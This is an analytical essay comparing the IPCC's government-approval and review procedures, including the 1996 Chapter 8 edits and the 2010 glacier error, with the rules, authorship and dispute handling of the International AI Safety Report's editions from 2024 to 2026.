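Shreekant Gupta, whom The Third Pole's *IPCC author slams report, especially summary* identifies as a coordinating lead author, said that opposition from countries with diverging views had kept material out of the full report as well as the summary. This need not contradict Stavins. Although the approval session did not change the chapters, governments had already influenced their outline and commented on the drafts, and authors who expect objections may censor themselves.

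### How much approval changes a summary

Berlin was unusual. A 2016 study by Mach and colleagues found that government review and approval generally made the summaries of recent assessments longer, by 17% to 53%. The summaries shrank only when a subject was highly sensitive and governments failed to agree. By several measures, the summaries were as readable as other professionally edited assessment summaries, and approval made some of them easier to read.

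Mach and colleagues also followed one summary through its entire revision. Most of the changes connected with government review and approval came before the approval session began, as the authors responded to written comments. Judging governments' influence fairly therefore requires comparing the early drafts with the final text, not just the versions from the first and last days of the session.

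These measurements of length and style cannot show whether a missing sentence was the most important one. Added length can also do harm. The sixth-cycle summary of Working Group III grew from 31 pages to 53 during approval, making it the longest the IPCC had produced, and Hughes suspects that some governments may have wanted its message to spread less easily. Chris Field, a former member of the IPCC Bureau, told the Rainforest Journalism Fund that approved text was "one-hundred percent consistent with the science", but admitted that some statements had ended up "like Christmas trees with 57 different qualifying statements".

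### Which governments can make themselves heard

Every government formally has the same right to speak, but many lack the staff to use it. On average, 111 governments have attended the session that approves the final synthesis of an assessment cycle. Hughes found that of the 177 countries that had attended at least one of these sessions, 104 typically sent a single delegate. One person cannot attend two contact groups at once or stay alert through several nights of talks, which continue in English after the interpreters leave.

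Hughes used IISD's published summaries to count who spoke when governments approved the three working group reports of the sixth cycle. The European Union, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made more than half of the recorded interventions.

| Delegations | Share of recorded interventions |
| --- | --- |
| European Union and its member countries | 24% |
| India | 15% |
| Saudi Arabia | 11% |
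| United States | 9% |
| Saint Lucia, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Trinidad and Tobago together | 6% |
| China | 3% |

Delegation size does not explain this ranking. Japan has sent the largest delegations to the synthesis sessions, with 15 members on average, but it spoke much less than India, which has averaged fewer than three. The three Caribbean states show that small countries can make themselves heard on a subject they care about, in this case the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C. They may need outside help, though. Three of the four delegates whom Saint Kitts and Nevis sent to the sixth-cycle synthesis session came from Climate Analytics, a research institute. The count also excludes contact groups and huddles, where much of the bargaining happens, because IISD does not name the countries that speak in them.

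Preparation probably matters more than the number of delegates. To change a technical sentence, a delegate needs an argument from a report of more than 1,000 pages, which several ministries and outside experts will ideally have read in advance. In an IPCC survey, 6 of 19 developing countries and economies in transition said they had done no such review for the 2001 and 2007 assessments. Nineteen answers are too few for a firm estimate, and Hughes suspects the true share was higher, since the least-prepared governments were also unlikely to reply.

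Long service helps too. David Warrilow represented the United Kingdom from 1995 to 2016, and other delegates often asked him to chair contact groups or suggest a compromise. Mohammad Al Sabban, who led the Saudi delegation for many years, knew the procedures equally well and had a reputation for using them to cause delay. Saudi objections have changed as the debate has moved on. In 2007 Saudi Arabia was still disputing how confident scientists could be that humans had caused most of the warming. By the sixth cycle its focus had shifted to how to respond to warming, and IISD recorded seven attempts to insert "unabated" into sentences about cutting emissions. The word limits a sentence to uncaptured emissions, which leaves room for fossil fuels with carbon capture.

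The approval session gives some developing countries influence that they lack during drafting. In the fifth and sixth cycles, 14 countries supplied 60% of the authors who drafted the summaries, and the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom alone supplied 34%. Hughes argues that the session is where developing countries can contest how northern scientists have framed the problem. The dispute over income groups is a good example, whether or not the objectors were right. But countries such as India, Brazil and China, which can prepare thoroughly, benefit much more than a country with one exhausted delegate.

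### Ownership and dilution

The main defence of line-by-line approval is that governments find it hard to dispute what they have agreed to. Pachauri told the UN climate summit in 2009 that all the world's governments had approved the latest report and therefore had "full ownership" of its contents. Diplomats generally expect that nobody will reopen an approved statement in other negotiations. Outsiders can also hold governments to what they approved, and De Pryck notes that campaigners have begun to cite the summaries as evidence in climate lawsuits. Charles Kolstad, a Stanford economist who worked on the 2014 report, complained that "any diplomat can veto any sentence", but still thought it would be a mistake to move policymakers away from the process.

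This ownership has limits. In 2018, after governments approved the IPCC's special report on 1.5°C of warming, the United States had a statement added to the meeting record saying that approving the summary did not mean endorsing all its findings. Two months later, at the UN climate conference, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia refused to let the conference "welcome" the report. Still, a government that has to explain why its approval was not an endorsement is in a weaker position than if it had never approved the summary.

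Critics say that the process that gives governments this ownership also makes the text vaguer. Governments can insert qualifications until a statement offends nobody, and De Pryck reports that the summaries tend to avoid naming the countries or industries responsible for a problem. Other researchers have proposed giving the Technical Summaries more prominence, or handing the most controversial political questions to bodies outside the IPCC.

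Both sides have good evidence, because approval does not affect all findings equally. It works reasonably well for statements about the physical climate, where authors can use data to answer delegates' quibbles over a period or a percentage. It works badly for statements about governments' own conduct, as Stavins discovered. Victor, despite his criticism, said that a plain statement from the IPCC that humans are responsible for most of the changes in the climate signals "tremendous consensus". Governments could probably agree in the same way on what an AI system can do, but they would find it much harder to approve a sentence about whether their own AI laws work.

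### The disputed timetable and the American withdrawal

Governments can also weaken an assessment by disputing when it should appear. In the seventh cycle, the European Union, small island states and many others wanted all three working group reports in time for the second Global Stocktake, which ends in 2028. India, Saudi Arabia and several other governments replied that a compressed schedule would leave researchers and officials in developing countries too little time to contribute. Governments failed to agree on dates for the three reports at plenaries in Istanbul and Sofia in 2024 and in Hangzhou and Lima in 2025, although they settled the outlines in Hangzhou.

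The numbers on delegations and government reviews make the objection about capacity credible. The objection also suits governments that would prefer a stocktake without a new IPCC report to inform it, and outsiders cannot easily tell the two motives apart. Governments that postpone a report until after the stocktake reduce its influence without having to dispute the science or change the text.

The United States sent no delegation to the IPCC session in Hangzhou in February 2025. Katherine Calvin, who was NASA's chief scientist and a co-chair of Working Group III, did not attend either, and NASA ended the contract for the staff who supported her group. On 7 January 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the country to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC and the UN climate convention.

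The order has different legal consequences for the two bodies. The convention is a treaty, and a country leaves it one year after giving formal notice. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC by decision, without a treaty, so withdrawal in practice means that American officials stop attending and the government stops paying. A later president could presumably reverse it by sending a delegation again.

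The other governments can reach consensus without the United States, and may find it easier. But the United States, the largest historical emitter, will not have agreed to any of the sentences they approve, and it will not need to record its disagreement in the minutes.

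## Two disputes that changed the IPCC's rules, 1996 and 2010

Some of the IPCC's safeguards exist because people attacked its reports. In 1996 critics accused the scientists who wrote a chapter on human influence on the climate of rewriting it after governments had accepted it. In 2010 the IPCC had to admit that a claim about Himalayan glaciers in its 2007 report had no sound basis. Governments tightened the rules after both disputes, even though the 1996 accusation was mostly unfair.

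### Chapter 8 and the edits after Madrid

Chapter 8 of the second assessment, published in June 1996, examined whether the climate had changed more than natural variation could easily explain, and whether human activity was a cause. The Summary for Policymakers stated that "the balance of evidence" suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate". *The 1995 IPCC Report* (Edwards and Schneider, 1997) notes that caveats fill three-quarters of the paragraph containing those words. Even so, this was the first time the IPCC had agreed that people were probably a significant cause of the warming.

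The new evidence came from comparing simulated patterns of temperature change with observed ones. A brighter sun would warm the whole atmosphere, whereas greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere above it. Models that included only carbon dioxide had matched the observations badly, implying about 1°C of warming over the previous century, twice the measured amount, with more of it in the Northern Hemisphere. Researchers then added sulphate particles, which come from burning coal and oil and cool mainly the Northern Hemisphere. The simulated pattern now resembled the observed one, and the resemblance grew over time, as expected if human influence was increasing. Edwards and Schneider put the chance that the match was a coincidence at roughly 10%, so the case for human influence also depended on physical theory and records of past climates.

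Governments argued over the chapter in Madrid in November 1995. Several oil-producing and developing countries objected to its conclusions, and Kenya's only delegate proposed dropping it. The chair sent the objectors to a drafting group with about six of the authors. Saudi Arabia, which had led the opposition, sent nobody. When the Saudis objected again in the full session, the Kenyan replied that he too came from a small delegation but had managed to attend, and that the authors had convinced him. The opposition soon collapsed. This account comes from Stephen Schneider, a Stanford climatologist, who sat next to the Kenyan in the drafting group and paraphrased his words from memory.

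Ben Santer, the convening lead author, revised the chapter in early December. Reviewers and delegates had asked for clearer wording. They also wanted the chapter to follow the same structure as the others, so Santer removed its concluding summary, which no other chapter had. Houghton authorised the changes as co-chair of Working Group I. Nobody reviewed the chapter again, but the IPCC plenary accepted the whole report in Rome later that month.

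The Global Climate Coalition, an energy industry lobby group, compared the October draft with the published chapter and accused the IPCC of "scientific cleansing". In an email of 3 June, Santer (1996) noted that *Energy Daily* and the *Washington Times* had already used the group's nine-page analysis. The charge reached a much larger audience on 12 June, when the *Wall Street Journal* published *A Major Deception on Global Warming* (1996) by Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. Seitz wrote that he had never seen "a more disturbing corruption of the peer-review process". He said that more than 15 sections had been changed or deleted, and that nearly all the changes removed hints of scepticism. One deleted sentence had stated that no study to date had positively attributed any of the observed change to human causes.

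Santer and 40 colleagues replied that IPCC rules had required the changes. About a fifth of the chapter still dealt with uncertainties, and its main conclusion, that the results "point towards a human influence on climate", was the same before and after Madrid. *An open letter to Ben Santer* (1996), from the American Meteorological Society and UCAR, reproduced the reply in full because the newspaper had left out the 40 names. The newspaper had also cut more than half of a letter from the IPCC's chair and two co-chairs, including the part that explained the review process.

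Santer's argument was stronger on substance. Ten studies can point to a cause together even if none of them proves it alone, so the deleted sentence did not contradict the conclusion. But it was a useful warning, and the published chapter no longer included it in those words. Edwards and Schneider note that *Nature* judged the lobby group's analysis politically motivated and generally false, but also thought the edits might have produced a "subtle shift" towards the report's conclusions.

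Unnamed IPCC officials had told *Nature* that the edits were meant to make the chapter conform to the summary. In a letter to the *Wall Street Journal*, Fred Singer, a prominent climate sceptic, asked whether the summary should conform to the report instead. Paul Edwards later acknowledged, in the book chapter *Peer Review* (2022), that Santer had taken the sentence governments debated in Madrid and added it to chapter 8 as well as to the summary. The October draft already contained a similar conclusion, so this probably changed little. But Singer was right to see a problem, because the defence of line-by-line approval depends on governments not influencing the chapters.

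Both sides overstated their case on the rules. Seitz wrote that nothing in the rules permitted changes after acceptance, and Santer wrote that the rules required them. Edwards and Schneider found that the rules neither prohibited nor required such changes. Authors had to respond to comments, but no rule specified when a chapter became final. Schneider was on Santer's side, but this finding contradicted Santer's claim. He and Edwards also noted that no member government supported the complaint, which is good evidence that Santer had done what the governments in Madrid expected.

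In 1999 the IPCC revised its procedures and added review editors, but this did not satisfy the people who had made the accusation. Santer had already spent most of the summer of 1996 answering them, and Seitz had repeated the charge that August. Years later a television documentary, *The Great Global Warming Swindle*, revived it. The *Complaint to Ofcom Regarding The Great Global Warming Swindle*, addressed to Britain's broadcasting regulator, objected that the programme had not told viewers the events dated from 1996. The Kenyan delegate had changed his mind after watching the authors defend their work for several hours, but better rules were unlikely to persuade Seitz, who, according to Physics Today (1996), never contacted Santer, the other lead authors or IPCC officials before he published.

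### How the glacier claim passed review

The fourth assessment, published in 2007, had review editors, but they missed its most embarrassing mistake. The chapter on Asia in Working Group II's report stated that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035, "and perhaps sooner", if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. It cited a 2005 report by the environmental group WWF. *UN climate scientists review Himalayan glaciers claim* (Vaughan, 2010) reported that *New Scientist* had traced the claim to a 1999 interview with a scientist.

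The IPCC had kept the review comments and the authors' replies, so investigators could later reconstruct what happened. The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) found that six experts had reviewed the section in the first draft without criticising it. On the second draft, David Saltz of Ben-Gurion University pointed out that one sentence had the glaciers disappearing by 2035 and the next had them shrinking to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. The authors did not change the text and noted, "Missed to clarify this one". Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University doubted that the claim held for the large glaciers of the western Himalaya and cited research suggesting that some were growing. The authors replied that they could not get hold of her references and would consider them for the final version. The review editors did not make them follow this up.

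India's government also objected, calling a conclusion in the draft Summary for Policymakers "very drastic" and asking the authors to support it with a reference or delete it. The authors removed the boxed text and reworded the summary, which governments had to approve. But the erroneous claim remained in the chapter and the Technical Summary, which governments only had to accept. It seems nobody asked whether a statement too weak for the summary was also too weak for the chapter.

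The IPCC handled the discovery badly. In January 2010 India's environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, said the 2035 date was "not based on an iota of scientific evidence" (quoted in The Independent). An expert told AFP that he had warned of the mistake (Hood 2010, *In new row, UN climate body to probe Himalayan glacier forecast*). Pachauri, the IPCC's chair, played the matter down. "Theoretically, let's say we slipped up on one number," he told reporters, adding that the evidence for climate change was still overwhelming (AFP 2010).

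He was right about the rest of the evidence, but by then people also wanted to know how the number had got into the report. On 20 January the IPCC (2010) issued a statement that defended its broader conclusion about glaciers as "robust" before addressing the mistake. The IPCC regretted that authors had relied on "poorly substantiated estimates" and had not applied its standards properly. The statement did not mention 2035 or promise a correction. MIT Technology Review's *Climate Change Authority Admits Mistake* (2010) relied on Christopher Field, the new head of Working Group II, to confirm which claim the statement referred to.

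According to the InterAcademy Council, the statement came more than a month after the error had become widely known. IPCC leaders said their main communications post was vacant and the teams behind the 2007 report had disbanded. An informal executive team made decisions between annual plenaries, but others sometimes ignored or overruled it.

### The InterAcademy Council's review

Shortly before the glacier story broke, someone leaked emails between climate scientists at the University of East Anglia and elsewhere. Critics said the emails showed attempts to misrepresent data. On 10 March 2010, Pachauri and Ban Ki-moon, the UN secretary-general, asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to examine how the IPCC worked.

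The head of the IPCC had thus helped to commission its review, and one of its two parent bodies, the UN Environment Programme, paid for it under a $950,000 contract. But the council's board, made up largely of the presidents of science academies, chose the twelve reviewers. Harold Shapiro, a Princeton economist, chaired the group. They held public hearings, interviewed experts and posted a questionnaire online. More than 400 people contributed, including known critics such as John Christy, who complained that lead authors did not always cite views they disagreed with. The reviewers had only four months and examined procedures and management without re-examining the science. A Dutch government agency had separately checked the 2007 report and concluded that its key findings stood.

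The council judged the IPCC's process "successful overall" but said its management needed fundamental changes. The IPCC considered the recommendations at four sessions between October 2010 and June 2012 and adopted many, but not all, of them.

| Recommendation | What followed |
| --- | --- |
| Create an executive committee to act between plenaries | The IPCC agreed to set one up in May 2011 |
| Adopt a conflict-of-interest policy | The IPCC adopted one in May 2011 |
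| Adopt a communications strategy | The IPCC adopted one in June 2012 |
| Limit the chair to one assessment | Pachauri, chair for the fourth assessment, also chaired the fifth |
| Have review editors pick out the main issues, and let authors ignore editorial comments | In the sixth cycle, authors still had to answer every comment |

The InterAcademy Council also recommended changes to how the IPCC expressed uncertainty. In the 2007 report, "high confidence" meant about an 8-in-10 chance of being right. The council found that Working Group II had attached it to claims with little evidence and to claims too vague to refute. A minister would learn almost nothing from a sentence such as "warming will affect fisheries in some regions" (an invented example), even though it deserves high confidence. The council wanted authors to describe the amount of evidence and the level of agreement, and to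 give probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with enough evidence. The IPCC revised its guidance, and its confidence levels no longer stand for percentages.

The IPCC's rules now also include a protocol for correcting published reports. It covers mistakes that authors could have avoided with the information available to them, but not differences of opinion or findings that came later. The 2035 claim would qualify because Fowler had pointed to contrary research before publication. Seitz's complaint about chapter 8 was a dispute about emphasis, so it would not qualify.

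### Conflicts of interest

Before 2010 the IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy for its leaders or authors. Critics had questioned Pachauri's work advising energy companies and serving on their boards. The InterAcademy Council did not investigate those claims, but it recommended a rigorous policy for everyone directly involved in preparing reports, including the chair. The IPCC (2011) quoted that recommendation when it adopted its policy in Abu Dhabi.

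The current policy (IPCC, 2024) distinguishes a conflict of interest from a bias, meaning a strongly held point of view. An economist who has argued for a carbon tax for twenty years has a bias, which the IPCC addresses by putting people who disagree with each other on the same team. If the economist also owns shares in a company that could profit from the report's conclusions, that is a potential conflict, and the economist must disclose it. Under the policy, the IPCC expects author teams to include people with different affiliations, which helps explain why an oil company's employee can still be an author.

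Under the IPCC's (2012) rules, difficult cases go to a committee made up of the elected members of the executive committee and two legal experts appointed by the IPCC's parent bodies. The IPCC's senior scientists therefore judge their own colleagues and outnumber the outsiders. An independent panel would look more impartial, though it might struggle to tell a trivial research grant from one that mattered.

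### Whether the changes worked

The reforms have not removed the conditions that let the glacier error through. The InterAcademy Council worried that authors could not deal properly with the 90,000 comments on the fourth assessment, and the sixth drew almost 200,000. Edwards, a lead author in that cycle, admits in *Peer Review* that some comments may not have received enough attention. He recalls that one of his chapter's review editors was "exceptionally diligent" and the other two less so. The co-chairs responsible for a report also still help choose its review editors, which the council said kept the review from being truly independent.

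There is little good evidence on whether the reforms restored trust. The InterAcademy Council cited polls from early 2010 showing that public confidence in climate science had fallen in the United States and Britain. The polls cannot separate the effect of the glacier error from that of the leaked emails, and they measured confidence in climate science rather than in the IPCC itself. Governments seem to have lost less confidence. Seven of them, including the United States, helped pay for the review, and in 2014 governments still sent delegates to Berlin to argue over the next report's wording.

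## The International AI Safety Report's rules and first edition, 2023 to 2025

The IPCC's rules grew over decades, partly in response to disputes like those of 1996 and 2010. The British government had rules for the Safety Report ready within three months of announcing it. These rules fill 33 short paragraphs and leave most of the important decisions to the Chair.

### The commission at Bletchley

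On 2 November 2023, the last day of the Bletchley summit, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) announced that the countries present had "agreed to support" an international and independent report on frontier AI, the summit's term for the most capable general-purpose models. As host, the UK commissioned Bengio to chair the report and promised him a secretariat. Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, had won the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, and was a member of the UN's Scientific Advisory Board. He and his team were to summarise existing research and identify priorities for new work.

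Official accounts differ on who gave Bengio his mandate. In a press release from the same day, the UK government announced that the countries had agreed he would lead the report. In the summit chair's statement, also from the UK government, the countries only "welcomed the UK's initiative", and a British ministry had commissioned him. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a post on his website, Bengio described an "international mandate" that followed a resolution by 30 countries. None of these accounts mentions a vote like the one governments hold to elect the IPCC's leaders. A country that only welcomed a British initiative has committed itself to very little and can easily withdraw its support.

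The secretariat was based in the UK's AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025), a government body that tests advanced AI models. By January 2025, eight of the secretariat's ten members worked there. The other two came from Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal, which also supplied the scientific lead, Sören Mindermann. The UK agreed with the participating countries to keep providing the secretariat until the report had a long-term international home, according to the UK government's web page for the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

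The UK government published the rules on 1 February 2024, along with the names of the first Advisory Panel. Its press release, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, described the principles as "inspired by best practice" at bodies such as the IPCC. According to the web page for the 2025 edition, the Chair and the Advisory Panel agreed the rules. But *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) says that the UK "unilaterally established the procedures". The panel's members may well have consented to the rules, but they probably had little chance to negotiate them as a group, because the government announced the panel and the rules on the same day. In the IPCC, by contrast, governments adopt and amend the rules themselves in the plenary.

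The paper that made this criticism also called the interim report the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of the risks of advanced AI. One of the paper's 24 authors, Kwan Yee Ng, was already a writer on the Safety Report, and Claire Dennis, one of its two lead authors, had joined the report's secretariat by January 2025.

### What the Chair decides

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out rules under which the Chair takes advice from the Advisory Panel but makes the final decision on the report's scope, writing group members and content, "including wording in the final version".

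| Decision | IPCC | Safety Report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who leads | Governments elect the Bureau | The UK commissioned the Chair |
| What the report covers | Governments agree the outline | The Chair decides |
| Who writes | The Bureau chooses, mostly from nominees | The Chair appoints the writers |
| Wording of the summary | Governments and authors agree every sentence | The Chair decides |
| Disagreement that remains | Governments delete the text or record a differing view | The Chair decides, and panel members may record a differing view |

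The Chair also appoints senior advisers, who give the writers "direction, advice, and support". The rules call for a range of backgrounds and expertise, but they set no regional or gender targets and do not provide for nominations of writers. The secretariat can suggest names. It also collates the Advisory Panel's comments and coordinates the resulting edits, so British officials handled the text but had no say over its final wording. In his foreword to the May 2024 interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Bengio, 2024)*, the Chair wrote that the UK had agreed to give the scientists "complete independence", and that this had been important to him.

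Bengio used his power over scope to restrict the interim report to general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The Advisory Panel commented on the scope early on, and he was "confident that this was the right decision". Pouget and colleagues pointed out that this excluded recommendation algorithms and facial recognition, which already affect many people. The report also concentrated on risks, while many governments care at least as much about the benefits of AI. In the IPCC, governments would have debated these choices when they agreed on the outline. A government that wanted a different Safety Report could only ask its nominee to raise the matter with Bengio.

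Giving one person this much authority lets a report respond faster to new evidence. Writing on the first full edition ended on 5 December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced that a new model, o3, had scored well above any earlier model on several difficult tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio added a two-page note about the results to the front of the edition, which the UK government published on 29 January 2025. He wrote that the results suggested progress might stay fast or even accelerate, and advised readers to keep this in mind when reading the risk assessments. He also admitted that, until recently, he had been among the experts who thought one of the tests was out of reach. The IPCC could not have responded within weeks, because any new text would have had to go through review. But the note also gave ministers, in the opening pages, Bengio's own interpretation of evidence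 that the writing group had not assessed in the main text.

### Company sources and policy advice

Because the field moves quickly, the rules allow the writers to cite work that has not been peer reviewed, as long as it is "high-quality", a term the rules do not define. The interim report cites OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and the user documentation for the image generator Midjourney. It also cites Google's announcement of the model Gemini 1.5, a blog post that the IPCC's rules would exclude.

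Bengio and his team put an asterisk beside any source that an AI company published, and beside any preprint on which at least half the authors worked for one. Half of the first 38 references have an asterisk. These come from the opening chapters, which describe leading models, so the share is probably lower in the chapters on social harms. Some company research has no asterisk. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, is unmarked because it appeared at a peer-reviewed conference, even though its authors worked mainly at Google.

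A report limited to peer-reviewed research would give governments little information about the newest models. Readers can at least tell from the asterisks that a company may be describing its own product, but not what the company left out. Pouget and colleagues noted that much of the best evidence is proprietary, and that competition and legal worries could affect what companies choose to share. Citing sources that have not been peer reviewed is also risky if no one checks them properly, as the IPCC's glacier error shows.

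The rules ban all policy recommendations and require reports to be "neutral on policy issues". Neither the interim report nor the first full edition proposed a law or a treaty, but both gave advice, although of a general kind that few governments would object to. The interim report argued in its conclusion that "the precautionary principle implies an urgent need to broker consensus" and to put resources into addressing the risks. That principle, which calls for action against a serious threat before the evidence is complete, is disputed in policymaking. The first full edition no longer invoked it in the conclusion, but still referred to "an urgent need to work towards international agreement" and to fund work on the risks.

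### How the dispute rule works

The last three paragraphs of the UK government's rules deal with disagreement. They set out these steps:

1. The Chair and the secretariat try to reach consensus among the members of the Advisory Panel on the report's content.
2. If the panel's meetings do not produce consensus, the Chair makes the final decision on the substance of the differing views.
3. The panel then receives a near-final version. Members who still disagree may have their differing views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

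Suppose a draft said that people might lose control of advanced AI within a few years, and a panel member considered this speculation. Bengio and the secretariat would first look for wording the whole panel could accept. If they found none, Bengio could keep, change or remove the sentence. The member could then have an objection printed in the report but could not block the sentence.

A writer who thought the same sentence was speculation would not have that right, and neither would a senior adviser, because the rule covers only panel members. The people who know the evidence best therefore have no guaranteed way to put their names to a disagreement. They could still argue for a change to the text, because another rule requires reports to present expert disagreement objectively. But the Chair would decide whether their view appeared, and in what words. The rules have no equivalent of the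 IPCC's review editors.

A differing view also carries less weight than in the IPCC, where governments try to avoid being named alone in a footnote. Members of the Advisory Panel have no approval role, so they risk little by adding a dissenting note, but they also gain little leverage from it because Bengio can publish without their agreement.

### The two notes from Ireland

The interim report's section on differing views, on page 86, contains two notes, both by Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee and then an official at Science Foundation Ireland. In the first, he objected that the tone was "excessively negative". He warned that readers might conclude that the outlook for humanity was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers might then take less notice of the report. In the second, he asked for future versions to assess generative AI's effects on education, democratic processes and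 the information people rely on, and to cover the regulatory approaches that could reduce such risks. He also considered the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission.

The two notes concern the report's tone and omissions, not its scientific findings. A report that mainly covers risks is likely to sound negative. The other 31 panel members added no notes, perhaps because they were satisfied or because they saw no point in objecting to a text that did not bind their governments.

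In his "Chair's note on the interim report", Bengio listed the report's shortcomings. The team had worked very quickly and left many important issues out or covered them only briefly. He wanted the next report to be more explicit about how convincing particular studies were, and to give more space to the environment and to the "AI divide" between countries that benefit from the technology and those that do not. He had kept company representatives out to avoid conflicts of interest, but now invited evidence from companies and civil society.

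The first full edition has no section on differing views. The rules also allow differing views in footnotes, so the lack of a section does not prove that every panel member agreed with the text. The experts wrote in the conclusion that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major".

Seoighe, at least, seemed content. In Silicon Republic's *'The stakes are high'* (2025), he said that Ireland had objected to earlier drafts over human rights and that the team in the UK had addressed this in later versions. He also defended the focus on risk, saying the report's purpose was to ask what can go wrong. The new edition opens with a fuller explanation of its focus and acknowledges that in most applications AI helps people and organisations. The satisfaction of one dissenter is weak evidence, but it suggests that a recorded objection could influence the next version.

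The larger disagreement was about how soon people could lose control of AI. Seoighe told Silicon Republic that some experts thought this could happen fairly soon, while others thought it was decades away. The conclusion of the first full edition describes the same split without saying who holds each view or how many do. The 2024 rules did not require anything like the IPCC's confidence scale. A minister could learn from the report that experts disagreed about the most serious risks, but not whether they were evenly divided or a few outliers disagreed with a large majority.

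### Who advised and who wrote

The first full edition names 96 experts, including Bengio and Mindermann.

| | Interim report, May 2024 | First full edition, January 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 75 | 96 |
| Advisory Panel | 32 | 33 |
| Writers, including the lead writer | 16 | 29 |
| Senior advisers | 26 | 32 |
| Companies among the reviewers | None | 14 |
| Section on differing views | Two notes, both from Ireland | None |

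Thirty countries, the European Union and the UN nominated members of the first Advisory Panel, and the OECD joined for the full edition. Governments interpreted the role differently. Brazil, China and India chose university or academy scientists. France and the United States sent officials, and Canada sent its chief science adviser. Italy chose a legal expert who worked for a government undersecretary. Japan nominated Hiroaki Kitano, Sony's chief technology officer, and Mexico and the Philippines also chose people from private companies. So although Bengio excluded company representatives from the interim report, the exclusion did not apply to government nominees.

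This mixture makes it hard to tell whom a panel member spoke for. An official from the US Department of Commerce would presumably have checked an important comment with colleagues, but a professor in São Paulo might have offered only a personal opinion. According to a UK government notice updated in July 2025, members also "share and promote the findings" in their own countries, which is an awkward thing to ask of someone whose objections the Chair may have overruled.

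Governments committed themselves to almost nothing. A disclaimer in both editions states that the report does not represent the views of the Chair, any individual writer or adviser, or any government that supported it. The wording had become more cautious by October 2025, when the contributors' page of a shorter update, supported by the UK government, described the panel as having "provided technical feedback only". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) repeats those words and no longer lists the United States among the countries that nominated a panel member.

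The writers were less international than the panel. More than half of the 29 worked for American universities and research groups, and none gave an affiliation in Africa, Latin America or India. Affiliation is an imperfect measure, but by it, 42% of the IPCC's latest authors work in the global south. The Safety Report's senior advisers came from a wider range of countries, including Brazil, Chile and South Korea.

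The contributors' opinions about AI were more varied. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, an adviser on both the interim and full editions, and Geoffrey Hinton, who joined for the full edition, have both warned that AI could threaten human survival. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who advised on both editions, is a prominent sceptic of such warnings. So is his colleague Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI Snake Oil* with him and joined the writing group for the full edition. Deborah Raji, a writer on both editions, is known for her research on bias in facial recognition. In Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety*, Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament and another adviser, responded to the interim report by urging leaders to deal with present-day harms such as bias and disinformation while preparing for more powerful systems.

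Not everyone who worked on the report feared a catastrophe, and the sceptics' presence probably made it harder to present extreme risks as settled fact. But Bengio, whose own public warnings have drawn criticism, chose every writer and senior adviser, and a list of names cannot show whose arguments he accepted. The disclaimer also means that the inclusion of Narayanan's and Kapoor's names does not prove that they agreed with any particular sentence.

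Outside reviewers had a larger role in the full edition. For the interim report, the secretariat thanked five British organisations for their support and comments, including the AI Safety Institute itself. For the full edition, 19 civil society organisations and 14 companies reviewed the text. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu, but not OpenAI. The UK government says there was "no industry or government influence over the content", although it also says on the same web page that the Chair and writers considered all feedback and included it where needed. A comment that led to a change did influence the content, so the claim is more convincing if it means that no company or government could insist on a change.

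### Missing rules and unpublished comments

The 2024 rules covered only the interim and full versions of the first report, and required a review and an update before any further reports. The UK government page where they were published shows no revised version, and its only recorded update by October 2025 was a new list of panel members that July. No later rules have been found, though some may exist on the Safety Report's own website, where it has since moved. The government's page therefore doesn't show whether panel members still have the right to record a differing view.

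The rules also call for openness about the process and about "the interests of those contributing". Both editions list contributors' affiliations and note some job changes. For example, Pascale Fung of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology served as a senior adviser before she took up a post at Meta. Affiliations do not show whether a contributor owns shares in an AI company or is paid to advise one, and no published declarations of interest have been found.

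No review comments on the Safety Report, or replies to them, have been published. The IPCC publishes both, which helped investigators trace how the glacier error had passed review. Without a similar record, a reader who suspects that Google DeepMind or the American nominee persuaded the Safety Report's writers to soften a paragraph cannot look up the exchange, and Bengio cannot point to it if the suspicion is unfounded.

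## The 2026 Safety Report and the United States' refusal to back it

The second full edition of the Safety Report came out on 3 February 2026, about two weeks before an AI summit in Delhi. Bengio chaired it again, and nearly all the original participants, including China and the European Union, supplied advisers. The United States, home to many of the companies whose systems the report assesses, commented on drafts but declined to sign the final version.

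### Writers, reviewers and "where appropriate"

A team of 33 wrote the edition under Bengio, with Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers. Of the 31 who gave an affiliation, only Kwan Yee Ng gave one outside Europe and North America: Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. The team used evidence published before December 2025.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe two stages of review. Outside specialists read early drafts, and the team then sent a consolidated draft to the Advisory Panel, to 24 senior advisers, and to companies and civil society groups. The writers and the Chair considered the comments and incorporated them "where appropriate". IPCC authors must reply in writing to every comment on their first two drafts. Bengio's team describes no such requirement for itself, and no rule that gives a comment from a government's nominee more formal weight than one from a company.

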